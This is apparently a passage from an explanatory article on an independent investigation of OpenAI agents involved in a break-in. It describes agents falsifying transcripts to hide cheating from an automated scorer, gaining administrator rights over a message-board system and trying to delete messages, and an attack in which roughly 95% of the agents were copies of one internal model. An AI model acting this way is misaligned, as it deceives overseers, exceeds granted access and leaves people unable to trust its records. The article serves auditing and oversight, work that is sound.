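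OpenAI chose which transcripts to supply. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could miss agents that had helped in other ways. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for any agent that had used the main message board. It supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, including some from the first set.

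The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could use the two sets of records to check whether the second search had missed much. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 is large enough to support this conclusion, because if 5% of the messages had come from missing agents, the chance of finding an author for all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But this test could not detect an agent that took part in the attack without using the board.

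Most of the transcripts were also missing small parts of the agent's activity, often because its container had been reset. They included start and end times but not the time of each action, so the investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

#### Agents that falsified their own records

Until now, the likely forger of a training record has been the developer or one of its employees. In this case, the agents themselves tried to falsify their transcripts because they believed an automated scorer would read them and reject any solution obtained by cheating.

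Some succeeded on a small scale, making the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. Those they found were all obvious experiments, and they saw no sign of larger, hidden falsification, though they could not rule it out.

The investigators also could not rule out changes to the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but said that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, because they saw several failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones. If OpenAI had sent a hash of the board to an outsider every hour, the investigators could have checked whether anyone changed older messages on the 19th.

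An agent in RL training has a similar reason to falsify its transcript if its reward depends on the transcript. The program that records a rollout should therefore run outside the agent's sandbox, where the agent can't reach it.

#### What the investigators could not check

The records were too long for three people to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent reported that malicious code had been submitted under an innocent label but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

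OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but not their main conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and suggested the law should require outside investigations of serious incidents.

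OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out how the agents' behaviour arose during training, which is the largest gap for an auditor of training. Earlier incidents in training were also outside the investigation. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used that model. The investigators couldn't run the model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

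The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants later investigations to go further and examine whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Investigators would need the reward functions, rollouts and checkpoints of those runs, but OpenAI's November agreement with METR covers only one large RL run.
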